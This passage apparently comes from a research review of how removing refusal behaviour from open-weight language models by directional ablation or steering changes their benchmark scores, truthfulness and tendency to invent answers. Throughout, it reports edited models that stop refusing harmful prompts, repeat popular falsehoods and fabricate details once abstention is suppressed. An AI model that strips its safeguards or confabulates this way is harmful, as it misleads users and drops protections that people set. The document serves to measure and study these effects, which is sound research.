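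Most of these changes are within the noise, which Young puts at one to two points. All five edits of the 4-billion-parameter model scored lower than the original on MMLU-Pro and MBPP, which suggests a small but real loss. However, the five comparisons aren't independent, because they all use the same run of the original. If the original got a few answers right by luck in that run, every edited version would seem slightly worse.

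Qwen2.5-7B lost 3.6 points on MMLU in one study and no more than 1.7 on the harder MMLU-Pro in another. How each study edited the model probably matters more here than which test it used, as was the case for Yi-1.5-9B.

Across the 42 edited models, the mean change on the five tests ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points. This count excludes four control models, including an edited Gemma model that lost 21.4 points. The largest gain was in a version of Qwen2.5-7B that kept much of its safety training, since it still refused 53 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 72 percent for the original. The largest loss was in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, which lost 0.3 points on MMLU-Pro and 0.2 on GSM8K but 13.2 on MBPP. An edited Gemma model with 31 billion parameters lost 8.4 points on MBPP while its MMLU-Pro and GSM8K scores barely changed, so testing only knowledge and arithmetic would have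 missed the damage to both models.

The range also reflects how Young chose his models. For each combination of original model and method, he kept the version with the fewest refusals among those whose first-token predictions on harmless prompts stayed close to the original's. This screens out some badly damaged versions that someone less careful might publish. The screening can't fully explain the small losses, because he also tested eight edited models published by others, all with 24 to 32 billion parameters. Four of them refused less than his own best versions, and their mean scores were within one point of the originals'.

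### Models that reason at length

Young switched off the reasoning mode of the models that have one. In that mode, a model writes a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before it answers. People tend to use it for their hardest problems. If small errors accumulate over a chain, these models should be especially vulnerable.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested four reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen3-8B and the larger GPT-OSS-20B. Each model took AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and a short version of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles, before and after refusal ablation. Ten of the 12 scores fell, typically by 5 to 30 percent of the original score.

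These are relative losses, so they look larger than the percentage-point changes in the tables above. From a score of 50 percent, a 5 percent relative loss would be 2.5 points, and a 30 percent loss would be 15. Even so, many of the drops are larger than any in the two small models from Young's 2026 study.

Individual results are uncertain, particularly on AIME. For a model that solves 30 percent of the problems, one pass through 30 problems has a standard error of about 8 points, so a fall from nine correct answers to seven could easily be chance. The overall pattern is stronger evidence of a loss. If the edit had no effect and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, ten or more of the 12 scores would drop about 2 percent of the time. The true probability is somewhat higher because the 12 results come from only four edited models and so aren't independent.

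Refusal ablation may spare recall and harm long reasoning, but these results don't establish this. Qwen3-8B, one of the four models here, fits the idea to some extent because it lost nothing on MMLU in the control experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. But that experiment used a different edit. For the tests here, Yamaguchi and colleagues obtained the refusal direction from the models' activity during reasoning, so it may have included more of what reasoning needs. A better test would give the original and edited versions of one model the same problems, with reasoning mode on and off.

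### Lost ability or a lost answer

A model can fail a reasoning problem without having become worse at reasoning. It may run out of tokens before it reaches an answer, or write the correct answer in a form that the parser doesn't recognize.

Yamaguchi and colleagues measured the first problem, but only on 24 harmful prompts. The share of unfinished reasoning rose in all four models with the kind of edit they used for the benchmarks.

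| Model | Unfinished, original | Unfinished, edited |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.4% | 4.1% |

If the increase were the same on the benchmarks, unfinished answers could explain at most 2.3 points of any loss. But competition mathematics requires much more working than these prompts, so the edited models may have hit the limit more often there. In a second version of the edit, GPT-OSS-20B did not finish its reasoning in 40 percent of cases, sometimes because it was stuck in a loop or producing gibberish. Every such case would count as a wrong answer on a benchmark.

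The parser may have contributed to the large loss in Yi-1.5-9B. Young's 2025 study used strict matching on GSM8K, which accepts a number only if it follows a fixed marker, as in the worked examples the model sees first. A model that solves the problem but ends with "So she has 28 dollars left" gets no credit. His 2026 study used a flexible rule that also accepts a number elsewhere in the text. The strict rule can't be the only cause of the 18.81-point loss, since the other two edits of Yi kept their scores under the same rule. But this edit might have changed how the model ends its answers, and the scores alone don't show whether it did.

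The lengths of the problems would help to settle this. Suppose that GSM8K problems all took five steps. By the formula above, Yi's scores would then correspond to 93.4 percent accuracy per step before the edit and 87.8 percent after it. If the edit really made each step less reliable, long problems should suffer most. If it only made the model forget the marker in some answers, the same share of correct answers should disappear at every length. The two explanations predict different scores for short and long problems:

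| Steps in the problem | Original | Edited, if each step is less reliable | Edited, if some correct answers lack the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 77% | 64% |
| 5 | 71% | 52% | 52% |
| 8 | 58% | 35% | 42% |

The calculation also suggests that compounding errors don't fully explain the drop. A loss of 5.6 points per step is still well above the 1.56 points the model lost on MMLU. So either the edit harmed arithmetic more than recall, or the parser missed some of the answers the model gave.

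The most direct check is to read the answers. A tester can sort the answers that went from right to wrong into three groups: those that stop before a conclusion, those that give the correct result in an unexpected form, and those that are complete but contain a real mistake. The tester can rerun the first group with a higher output limit and improve the parser to handle the second. Only the third group is evidence of lost ability. It is also useful to sort the original model's wrong answers this way, because if the parser wrongly rejected a correct answer from the original, the scores can miss a loss on that question.

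Even widely used test software contains such faults. While preparing his 2026 study, Young found that the standard program for MBPP extracted code incorrectly, and that another program left a stray character in the output of Gemma 2 models. He had saved the models' answers, so he could correct the MBPP scores without running the models again.

### How the format changes the result

After Chacón Menke and Tan edited Qwen2.5-7B, the model seemed to lose its moral judgement on one test but keep most of it on another. The first test uses yes-or-no questions about whether everyday acts are wrong. The model's score fell from 73.7 to 53.7 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, because the edited model almost always answered "no". The second test, SafetyBench, uses multiple-choice questions about safety and ethics. The model's score on ethics and morality fell from 85.4 to 77.4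 percent, and its score on recognizing offensive content did not change.

A model may score near 50 percent on a yes-or-no test because it can no longer tell wrong acts from harmless ones, or because it can still tell them apart but favours "no" so heavily that it gives that answer for both. For example, when asked whether an act is wrong, it might give "yes" a probability of 40 percent for stealing from a colleague and 5 percent for watering a neighbour's plants. It would answer "no" to both and score 50 percent, even though it gave "yes" a higher probability for the theft.

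A tester can separate the two cases by comparing those probabilities or by reversing the question. If the edited model answers "no" both when asked whether an act is wrong and when asked whether it is acceptable, it has become biased towards "no". If it calls every act acceptable, the fault is in its judgement, or at least in how it applies that judgement. The losses of about 8 points on SafetyBench's questions about ethics and illegal activities suggest that the edit did some damage beyond creating a preference for one word.

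Multiple-choice tests can also hide what an edit changed. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tested unedited Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 3,668 four-option questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and on versions of the same questions written without the options. It reports that the models almost never refused when they had to reply with a letter, even on questions that Llama refused more than half the time without the options. They also answered those questions about as accurately as the ones they never refused.

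The options themselves were not the main cause. On questions that Llama usually refused but could answer correctly, telling it to reply with only a letter cut the probability of a typical refusal opening from about 50 to about 5 percent. Telling it only that the question was multiple-choice had much less effect.

The models' internal activity helps explain why an edit could go unnoticed in this format. The researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B's activity for each kind of prompt with the refusal direction. The last column below shows the surviving length, √(1 − *c*²), calculated here from their cosines, *c*.

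| Prompt | Cosine with the refusal direction | Length removed by ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful request | about 0.34 | about 6% |
| Hazardous question, open version | 0.11 to 0.12 | about 0.7% |
| Same question, letter required | about 0.035 | about 0.06% |
| Harmless request | about 0.03 | about 0.05% |

When a model has to reply with a letter, its activity has almost no component along the refusal direction, so deleting that direction removes almost nothing. Accordingly, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* found that the deletion left the models' letter choices essentially unchanged. The pattern was much weaker in Qwen3-8B, for which the researchers had few refused questions.

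The letter-only format is partly an advantage for measuring stored knowledge, because the original model rarely refuses such questions and so its refusals don't distort the comparison. But a stable score on them is weak evidence about the paragraphs an edited model will write for its users, because the refusal direction may have had more effect on those. A fuller test gives both models the same questions in both letter-only and written-answer formats, which helps to separate facts the edited model has lost from facts it no longer expresses.

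### Specialist subjects and further training

People often want an edited model for a particular field, such as medicine, and a general score reveals little about any one field. MMLU includes professional medicine, professional law and electrical engineering, but Chacón Menke and Tan report only the overall result, as does Young's 2025 study. Professional medicine makes up 272 of about 14,000 questions. If an edited model lost 10 points in medicine and none elsewhere, its MMLU score would fall by 0.2 points. The same loss in law, which has 1,534 questions, would lower the score by 1.1 points, and in electrical engineering, which has 145, it would lower the score by 0.1.

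No one appears to have published medical exam scores for a small model before and after its safety training was removed. The closest result is from the physical health section of SafetyBench, where all four models tested by Chacón Menke and Tan did worse after removal. Gemma-2-9B lost 10.2 points, Qwen2.5-7B 6.9, Llama-3.1-8B 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B 1.2. These drops are a reason for concern, but they don't show that the models lost any medical knowledge. The right answer to a safety question is often the cautious one, so a less cautious model could choose a different answer even if its medical knowledge hadn't changed.

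Young cites work on computer security by David and Gervais in which removing a single direction raised compliance with unsafe requests from 0.10 to 0.47, but raised a score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. A model can therefore answer many more requests and be hardly any better at security tasks. It could also have lost some skill, since part of the gain may come from tasks that the original model declined.

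The benchmark scores in this section all come from models whose weights were edited directly, so they may not hold for models that lost their refusals through further training. Such training can also remove refusals by accident. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) retrained several models to sound warmer. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, refusals fell from 708 to 56 among 14,000 answers to medical examination questions. If refusals were counted as errors, this drop alone could raise the score by up to 4.7 points and hide a real loss of medical accuracy. The researchers avoided this by excluding refusals before scoring.

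## Testing truthfulness on questions with popular wrong answers

Edited models' scores fall more consistently on TruthfulQA than on other common benchmarks. When Arditi and colleagues ablated refusal in 13 chat models, most scores for knowledge and reasoning barely changed, but all 13 models did worse on TruthfulQA. The drop is hard to interpret, though it is easy to reproduce. An edited model may have lost some facts, or it may still store them and repeat a popular mistake anyway. It may also just answer in a different style.

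### What TruthfulQA measures

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The correct answer is that the mirror breaks, but a model trained on a lot of human writing may answer that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods, because a model produces them by imitating its training text well. Multiplication mistakes are different, because a model would make fewer of them if it had learned its training text better.

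In the main version of the test, the model writes its own answer, and a judge decides whether the answer asserts anything false. "No comment" and "I don't know" count as truthful, so a model that declined every question would get a perfect truthfulness score. Lin and colleagues therefore also score whether answers are informative. Their human participant answered 94 percent of the questions truthfully, and 87 percent both truthfully and informatively.

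Counting refusals as truthful complicates tests of an edited model, because turning refusals into answers can only lower the score, whereas on most benchmarks it can only raise it. Suppose the original model declines 40 of 800 questions, and the edited model answers all 40 and gets 15 wrong. The edited model's truthfulness score is 1.9 points lower even if it does as well as the original on the other 760.

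The multiple-choice version avoids this problem because the model doesn't write anything. Each question comes with a list of true and false answers, and a program computes the probability the model assigns to each one. One scoring rule, MC1, gives a point if the single correct answer has the highest probability. Arditi and colleagues used another, MC2, which adds up the probabilities of the true answers and divides by the total for the whole list. If two true answers have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and two false ones have 0.03 and 0.04, the MC2 score for that question is 30 percent.

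### How the options give the answer away

One question asks whether water can turn into wine. One option says no, and the other three say yes, one citing miracles, one citing Jesus, and one giving no explanation. If either explained "yes" were right, the plain "yes" would be right too, so a test-taker who knows that only one option is correct can rule out both explained answers. The "no" also stands out as the only option that disagrees with the others. Critics built a program that used tricks like these without seeing the questions, and it got about two-thirds right on a sample where random guessing would get 22 percent.

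*New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA* (2025), a reply from the benchmark's creators, points out that the odd-one-out trick works when a model sees all the options together. The original scoring method computes the probability of each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives, so the trick can't explain the drop in edited models scored this way. The paper also introduces a simpler version, with one true and one false answer per question, and reports that models performed similarly on both versions.

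The two-answer version has a different flaw, which is that the wording can give away which answer is true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the wording, including length and the numbers of negations and hedging words. Without seeing the questions or having any information about their subjects, the classifier told true answers from false ones with 68.9 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 62.5 percent without the count of negations. According to the paper's web page, 25 percent of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the false ones.

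An edit that changes a model's style could therefore change its score. Fafuła found that edited models used fewer words expressing uncertainty, and true answers in TruthfulQA hedge a little more than false ones. The effect is probably small, because leaving out hedging lowered the classifier's score by only 0.9 points. A weaker tendency to begin with "No" could matter much more, but it would be odd to dismiss that as style. "No" is often the right way to begin when a question rests on a false belief, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that has stopped contradicting people is less truthful in a way its users would notice.

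Namjoo and colleagues also released a cleaned set that keeps 476 of the 790 pairs, on which their classifier scores only 52.2 percent. It would be useful to run an original and an edited model on both sets. If the edited model scored 4 points lower than the original on all 790 pairs but almost the same on the cleaned set, the cues in the wording would probably be the cause.

### How far scores fall

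For the largest model in each of five families, Arditi and colleagues reported drops of 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points. This was the first sign that refusal ablation has a specific cost. Their results for small models are less well known:

| Model | TruthfulQA, original | TruthfulQA, edited | Change | Change on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B | 41.7% | 37.1% | −4.6 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 45.8% | 40.4% | −5.4 | −0.1 |
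| Yi-6B | 50.1% | 44.2% | −5.9 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-7B | 47.1% | 44.7% | −2.4 | +0.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 45.3% | 41.6% | −3.7 | −0.7 |
| Qwen-7B | 51.6% | 47.9% | −3.7 | −2.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 51.7% | 48.3% | −3.4 | −0.8 |

These seven models lost an average of 4.2 points on TruthfulQA and 0.6 on MMLU. TruthfulQA scores fell for all 13 models in the study, which would happen about once in 8,000 tries if each score were equally likely to rise or fall. Models from the same family resemble each other, so the real odds are less extreme, but chance is still not a plausible explanation. Arditi and colleagues ran the tests without a chat template, so the scores are a poor guide to how these models would answer in a chat.

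Wollschläger and colleagues reproduced the drop in TruthfulQA scores after refusal ablation in 2025, and in 2026 Kabir and Tiganj measured drops of 2.7 points in a Qwen model and 4.2 in a Llama model. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* reports the 7.1-point drop, from 71.5 to 64.4 percent, in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The drop doesn't seem to be limited to refusal ablation. Arditi and colleagues cite 2023 work by Yang and colleagues in which further training removed a model's safeguards and its TruthfulQA score also fell.

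Arditi and colleagues suggest that the benchmark is sensitive because its topics, such as conspiracies and stereotypes, are close to what models refuse. In one example, they asked Llama-3-8B why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original model rejected the premise. The edited model said there was no definitive proof, but then offered reasons why a government might hide the truth, including fear of panic.

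*New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA* suggests that a TruthfulQA score depends partly on background knowledge and partly on what it calls a truthful orientation. Chat models score well above models without chat training that have similar general benchmark scores, so chat training seems to teach models to reject popular mistakes. Removing safety training might undo some of that, which would explain why the MMLU scores in the table hardly changed. However, MMLU covers different facts, so its results can't rule out the loss of a few specific ones.

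### The truth margin

Accuracy on the two-answer version depends only on which answer the model finds more probable. The *truth margin* also takes account of how much more probable. It is the log-probability of the best true answer minus that of the best false answer, each averaged per token:

margin = log P(true) / tokens in true answer − log P(false) / tokens in false answer

The averaging matters because every additional token lowers an answer's total probability, and true answers in TruthfulQA tend to be slightly longer.

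For the question of what happens if you swallow chewing gum, the true answer is that it passes through your digestive system, and the popular false answer is that it takes seven years to digest. If the original model assigns a log-probability of −12.0 to the true answer, which has 8 tokens, and −12.6 to the false answer, which has 7, the per-token averages are −1.50 and −1.80. The margin is then −1.50 − (−1.80) = +0.30.

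In the edited model, the true answer's score falls to −1.70 per token and the false answer's stays at −1.80, so the margin shrinks by 0.20 to +0.10. Both models rank the true answer first, so accuracy doesn't change, even though the edited model has moved most of the way towards the popular mistake. On a question with an original margin of only +0.10, the same shift would produce a margin of −0.10 and a wrong answer.

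A margin is more sensitive than accuracy, but style affects it too. If an edit made a model blunter, the margin would shrink on questions where the true answer is worded cautiously.

### An experiment with probes

In July 2026 an author posted an experiment on a forum that was designed to distinguish whether a model had lost knowledge or had only changed which answer it chose. The forum's automatic filter rejected the post under a rule against text written with a language model's help. The rule concerns the writing, so the rejection is not evidence against the measurements. But the results come from a single author who edited each model only once, so they are better treated as a lead to follow up than as a finding.

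The author used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activity. The statements "Lisbon is in Portugal" and "Lisbon is in Spain" produce different points in a model's activation space. If true statements tend to lie in one region and false ones in another, a probe can learn the boundary and classify statements it wasn't trained on. The author reasoned that erased knowledge should make the probe less accurate, while a change in the model's choice of answers should not affect its accuracy.

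In a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy was 0.873 before refusal ablation and 0.867 after. The share of questions on which the model found the true answer more probable fell from 0.499 to 0.463. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The truth margin fell by an average of 0.113 in Qwen and 0.082 in Llama. It fell by only about 0.015 in Yi-1.5-9B and Gemma-2-9B, and neither lost a significant number of correct answers. The author concluded that the models that got worse still had the knowledge but had become more likely to give the popular false answer.

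The original Qwen model gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one on 49.9 percent of questions, which is no better than chance. When the same model wrote its own answers, 81.4 percent of them contained no falsehood. Readers should therefore be cautious about the output measure, since the probability of a particular sentence is evidently a poor guide to what this model will write. A model can give a low probability to "it will pass through your digestive system" because it would word the point differently. The benchmark's creators recommend showing the model both answers and asking it to choose, which would have been a better test.

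The author checked whether style could explain the shift, using the answers' length, word frequency and a measure of fluency. Together these explained at most 3 percent of the variation between questions. But the check left out hedging, as well as negation, which Namjoo and colleagues later found to be the strongest cue. The author also says that nobody can game the two-answer version, but Namjoo and colleagues' classifier disproves this.

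### Does a working probe mean the knowledge is intact?

A probe, or simple classifier, trained on TruthfulQA may have learned to recognize the style of true answers. Namjoo and colleagues tested this by training a probe on each of nine unedited language models' internal representations of the TruthfulQA answers. They then wrote 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the style of a true one, with negations, hedging and extra length, and the true answer was a bare statement.

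The classifier for Llama-3.2-3B picked the true answer in only 26.7 percent of the reversed pairs, far worse than guessing. On another 131 pairs written without regard to style, it got 63.4 percent. Training it on the cleaned set instead raised its score on the reversed pairs to 45.0 percent. Training it on a random set of the same size gave 24.2 percent, so the improvement was not due to the smaller amount of data. Of the nine models, four scored below 45 percent on the reversed pairs and four scored above 58 percent.

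Editing a model's weights doesn't change the test sentences. "No, there is no evidence that…" still contains two negations, and the edited model's activity will still reflect them. A probe that relied on such cues would stay accurate even if the edit had erased the facts from the model. The probe in the July experiment can't have relied only on the six features, because those features alone give 68.9 percent accuracy and the probe reached 87.3. But some of its accuracy may have come from them, and no edit would remove that part.

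Even a probe that tracks truth shows only that the model's activity differs between true and false statements it is given, not that the model can produce the true one itself. Producing it is harder, just as a person may recognize a name they couldn't have recalled. A probe trained separately on the edited model can also adapt to changes in how that model represents truth, while the model's later stages, which turn this activity into words, may not.

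The results are also consistent with a small loss in the probe's score. If the author scored the probe on 790 items, an unpaired 95 percent interval for the change runs from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 2.7. The rate of choosing true answers fell by 3.6 points, so the probe's score could have fallen by as much. A paired comparison would give a narrower interval and might rule out a loss of that size.

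Two methods better test whether an edited model retains the facts. Lin and colleagues wrote *matched controls* by changing one to three words in a TruthfulQA question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form. If an edited model does worse than the unedited one on the original questions but equally well on the controls, the damage is probably specific to popular misconceptions. A tester can also show the edited model the true and false answers to each question it now gets wrong, in both orders, and ask which is right. If it reliably picks the true one, it hasn't lost the fact. Rewriting both answers in the same style first would remove most of the cues that could give away the true one.

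### When models answer in their own words

The July post also reports a test in which three models gave open-ended answers to all 790 questions, before and after the edit. The predictions and analysis plan were written down beforehand. A language model judged each answer without being told which version had produced it. An answer counted as false only if a second model also judged it false.

| Model | Answers with a falsehood, original | Answers with a falsehood, edited |
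|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 27B | 18.6% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.2% | 47.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31.5% | 30.8% |

In Qwen, 115 answers went from truthful to false and 20 went the other way. McNemar's formula gives 95² / 135, or about 67, which is far larger than chance would be likely to produce. Llama's smaller rise in false answers is also very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.00005). The doubts about these results concern what the judges counted.

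The judges' agreement with human labels was 0.61 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the judges and the people had each called a quarter of the answers false, they would have disagreed on roughly 15 percent of all answers. The judge that Lin and colleagues trained for the benchmark matched human verdicts on 90 to 96 percent of answers. Errors that depend on how an answer is written could create a difference of 12 points between the original and edited models, but random errors shouldn't, because they would affect both alike.

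Length is a more serious problem, because a single false detail makes the whole answer count as false. Suppose every claim a model makes has a 2 percent chance of being wrong. An answer with 10 claims will contain a falsehood 18 percent of the time, and one with 18 claims 30 percent of the time. An edited model that wrote more could therefore produce a rise as large as Qwen's even if each claim were as accurate as before. An IT practitioner at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court informally tried the edited Llama model from *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* and found it wordier, which is a small hint that edited models do write more.

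An example in the July post fits this explanation quite well. When asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the original Qwen model answered that the tune has no recorded composer, and the edited model named one. The author attributes much of the increase to invented details like this in otherwise correct answers. Inventing such details is closer to making up an answer to an unknown fact than to repeating a popular mistake, and it needs a different kind of test.

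A tester who uses free-form answers should therefore count claims as well as answers. If the original model makes 8,000 claims with 160 errors and the edited model makes 14,000 with 280, both are wrong 2 percent of the time, and the edited model is only making more claims. Its users will still see more false claims, so both the error rate and the number of errors are worth reporting.

### Are careless edits to blame?

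The drop on TruthfulQA might come from careless editing, since some people who publish edited models don't check for side effects. Two forum posts from June 2026 tested this idea on Qwen3.5-27B. The first measured a widely downloaded edited version whose publisher described the edit as crude. This version lost only 0.7 points on MMLU but 6.9 on TruthfulQA. The poster guessed that the crudeness caused about three-quarters of the TruthfulQA loss, then made a second version using the procedure of Arditi and colleagues, which rejects edits that change the model's behaviour on harmless prompts too much.

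| Qwen3.5-27B | TruthfulQA, MC1 | TruthfulQA, MC2 | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.3% | 58.4% | 35 of 39 |
| Widely downloaded edit | 34.5% | 51.3% | 7 of 39 |
| Screened edit | 35.3% | 52.2% | 0 of 39 |

The guess was wrong. In this run, the model lost 7.0 points on MC2 after the first edit and 6.2 after the screened edit, a difference of only 0.8 points. The model also refused less after the screened edit, which rules out the simplest explanation for the small improvement, that the author had removed less of the safety training.

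The author concluded from this that about 88 percent of the loss is intrinsic to refusal ablation. That figure is too precise for two edits of one model. The 0.9-point gap between them could easily be noise, in which case screening made no difference. A third edit might have lost 3 points or 9. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in the July experiment appears to be the same screened edit, so that experiment isn't an independent confirmation. Both posts report the same drift on harmless prompts, 0.034 nats, which was too low to indicate the loss on TruthfulQA.

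The broader claim, that careful edits also do damage, has much better support. All 13 edits by Arditi and colleagues passed their screening, and all 13 models lost accuracy on TruthfulQA. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model that lost 7.1 points had also gone through a search designed to keep its behaviour on other prompts close to the original's, so carelessness can't be the main explanation for these losses.

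It is still unclear how much the details of an edit matter. Wollschläger and colleagues found that the drop differed by about 40 percent between two kinds of edit. They also reported a loss of 8.3 points in a Gemma model, whereas the July experiment found no significant loss in Gemma-2-9B. The two studies used different edits and different scoring methods, and either could explain the discrepancy. Separating these explanations would require editing one small model in several ways and scoring every version with both methods, with a few random-direction controls for comparison.

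## Testing for invented answers when the model does not know

Most benchmarks give zero points for both "I don't know" and an invented answer. An edited model could therefore replace every "I don't know" with an invented answer and keep the same accuracy. The change shows up only when correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers are counted separately.

### Why accuracy misses the loss

Two unedited models show how much an accuracy score can miss. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each question asks for about 200 words on a randomly chosen subject, including three particular facts. For Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, birthplace and children. A program first checks whether the model declined to answer, described the right subject or described something else. If the model described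 the right subject, the program then checks the three facts.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Described the right subject | 38.80% | 38.80% |
| Abstained | 31.20% | 2.53% |
| Described something else | 30.00% | 58.67% |
| Requested facts missing or wrong, when the subject was right | 52.46% | 51.67% |

Based on these figures, Llama got about 18.4 percent of all the requested facts right and Gemma about 18.8 percent. A test that counted only correct facts would give them nearly the same score, although Gemma gave a hallucinated description almost twice as often. Robertson and colleagues conclude from the matching 38.80 percent that the two models have equally broad knowledge. Llama's may be slightly broader, since it might have been able to describe some of the subjects it declined.

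The difference here comes from how two companies trained their models, and neither model had its safety training removed. But an edited model that no longer declined to answer when it did not know would differ from its original in the same way. The program that sorts the descriptions agreed with human judges only 79 percent of the time, so a gap of two or three points on this benchmark would mean little.

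### How much three small models could lose

Kazei wrote ConfabQA, the set of 784 factual questions mentioned earlier, and put it to Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The questions cover science, history, culture and cinema. Some are about well-known facts, and others are about obscure facts that the models probably met in training. Most are about events after the models' *knowledge cutoff*, the date when their training data ends. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

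| Kind of question | Number | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, before the cutoff | 143 | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 153 | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the cutoff | 488 | 95 | 147 | 246 |
| All | 784 | 235 | 147 | 402 |

Qwen never abstained on an older question, however obscure. When asked who directed *Three Colours: Blue*, it named Jean-Pierre Jeunet instead of Krzysztof Kieślowski. Nearly all its abstentions began with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", so they seem to be triggered by a recent date in the question rather than by the model detecting that it lacks the answer. Testing an edited version of this model only on obscure older facts would show no loss of abstention, because the original never abstained on such questions.

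In the worst case, an edit would turn all 147 abstentions into wrong answers and change nothing else. Wrong answers would then rise from 402 to 549, or from 51.3 to 70.0 percent of the questions, while accuracy would stay at 30.0 percent.

The same change looks much smaller if the tester leaves abstentions out of the total, as Robertson and colleagues do in their main hallucination rates. Qwen attempted 637 of the 784 questions and got 63.1 percent of those attempts wrong. After the edit it would attempt all 784 and get 70.0 percent wrong, an increase of 7 points instead of the 19 found when abstentions are counted. Its accuracy on attempted questions would fall from 36.9 to 30.0 percent, and someone could easily mistake that drop for lost knowledge.

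This table covers only the 488 questions about events after the cutoff. The worst case differs greatly between the three models, though each answered 30 to 32 percent of the whole set correctly.

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Wrong if every abstention became an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 95 | 147 | 246 (50%) | 393 (81%) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 44 | 245 | 199 (41%) | 444 (91%) |
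| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 475 | 12 (2%) | 487 (nearly 100%) |

Llama gave the fewest wrong answers, so an edit could do it the most damage of this kind. How often a model abstains before the edit limits that damage, and a tester can measure this without an edited model.

An automated check of 400 of the recent questions flagged 22 for a wrong answer key or a false premise, and another 43 as ambiguous. A wrong key can cause a correct answer to be scored as wrong, or the reverse, but it can't change which responses count as abstentions.

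### Deciding what counts as an abstention

A model can say it doesn't know something and then invent an answer anyway. All 12 of Llama's wrong answers about recent events opened with common refusal phrases. A typical one began with "I'm not aware of", continued with "However, I can tell you that", and then stated something false. A script that searches for refusal phrases would have counted all 12 as abstentions.

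Some answers graded as abstentions are false statements. When asked who was US Attorney General in February 2025, Qwen replied that there was no United States Attorney General. Kazei had Qwen3-1.7B grade the answers, including its own, and it labelled this one as declining to answer. A stricter grader, a Google model with web search, regraded all 784 answers and changed 38 of the 147 abstentions to wrong.

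| Grader | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 235 | 147 | 402 (51.3%) | 549 (70.0%) |
| Google model with web search | 196 | 121 | 467 (59.6%) | 588 (75.0%) |

Changing the grader shifts the starting error rate by 8 points, which is more than some edits might shift it. Both versions of a model should therefore be graded by the same grader under the same written rules, and ideally the grader shouldn't be told which version wrote each answer. It is sensible to score an answer by what it ends up asserting. Under that rule, "I'm not certain, but the director was Jean-Pierre Jeunet" is a wrong answer, although the hedge matters when testing how well the model expresses its confidence.

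### What happens when something suppresses abstention

The worst case assumes that abstentions become errors and correct answers stay correct. Kazei tested both assumptions by looking for a signal of abstention inside the model and then trying to counteract it.

For each model, Kazei trained a probe on internal activity just before the first word of the response. For questions the model didn't answer correctly, the probe predicted whether it was about to abstain or give a wrong answer. A probe can do this using clues in the question, such as a recent year, without detecting anything about the model's own decision. Kazei therefore compared it with four classifiers that had no access to the model's activity. One used the words of the question, another used simple features such as length and dates, a third added the subject area to those features, and the fourth also added the difficulty category.

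| Model | Probe | Best classifier without internal activity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.4% | 82.0% | +7.4 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | 83.9% | 67.6% | +16.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.8% | 93.6% | +2.2 points |

Llama's margin is within the noise because the model abstained so often that always predicting abstention would be right 91.9 percent of the time. On two other trivia datasets, where its behaviour was less predictable, its probe's margins were 18 and 25 points. So the activity of all three models contains information about whether they will abstain, beyond what can be predicted from the question. On ConfabQA, a probe for whether Qwen's answer would be correct did only 2.4 points better than the best classifier, so for this model abstention is much easier to predict from its activity than correctness.

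Kazei then pushed Qwen's activity away from abstention on 30 questions that it had declined and 30 that it had answered correctly.

| | No push | Smaller push | Larger push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined questions: still abstained | 100% | 40% | 17% |
| Declined questions: now wrong | 0% | 53% | 77% |
| Correct answers: still correct | 100% | 100% | 93% |

At either strength, Qwen correctly answered only about two of the 30 questions it had declined, so it had mostly declined questions it couldn't answer. The smaller push is better evidence because random pushes of that size left at least 29 of the 30 abstentions in place. At the larger size, one of three random pushes turned 16 abstentions into wrong answers, so a large enough push can evidently break abstention whatever its direction.

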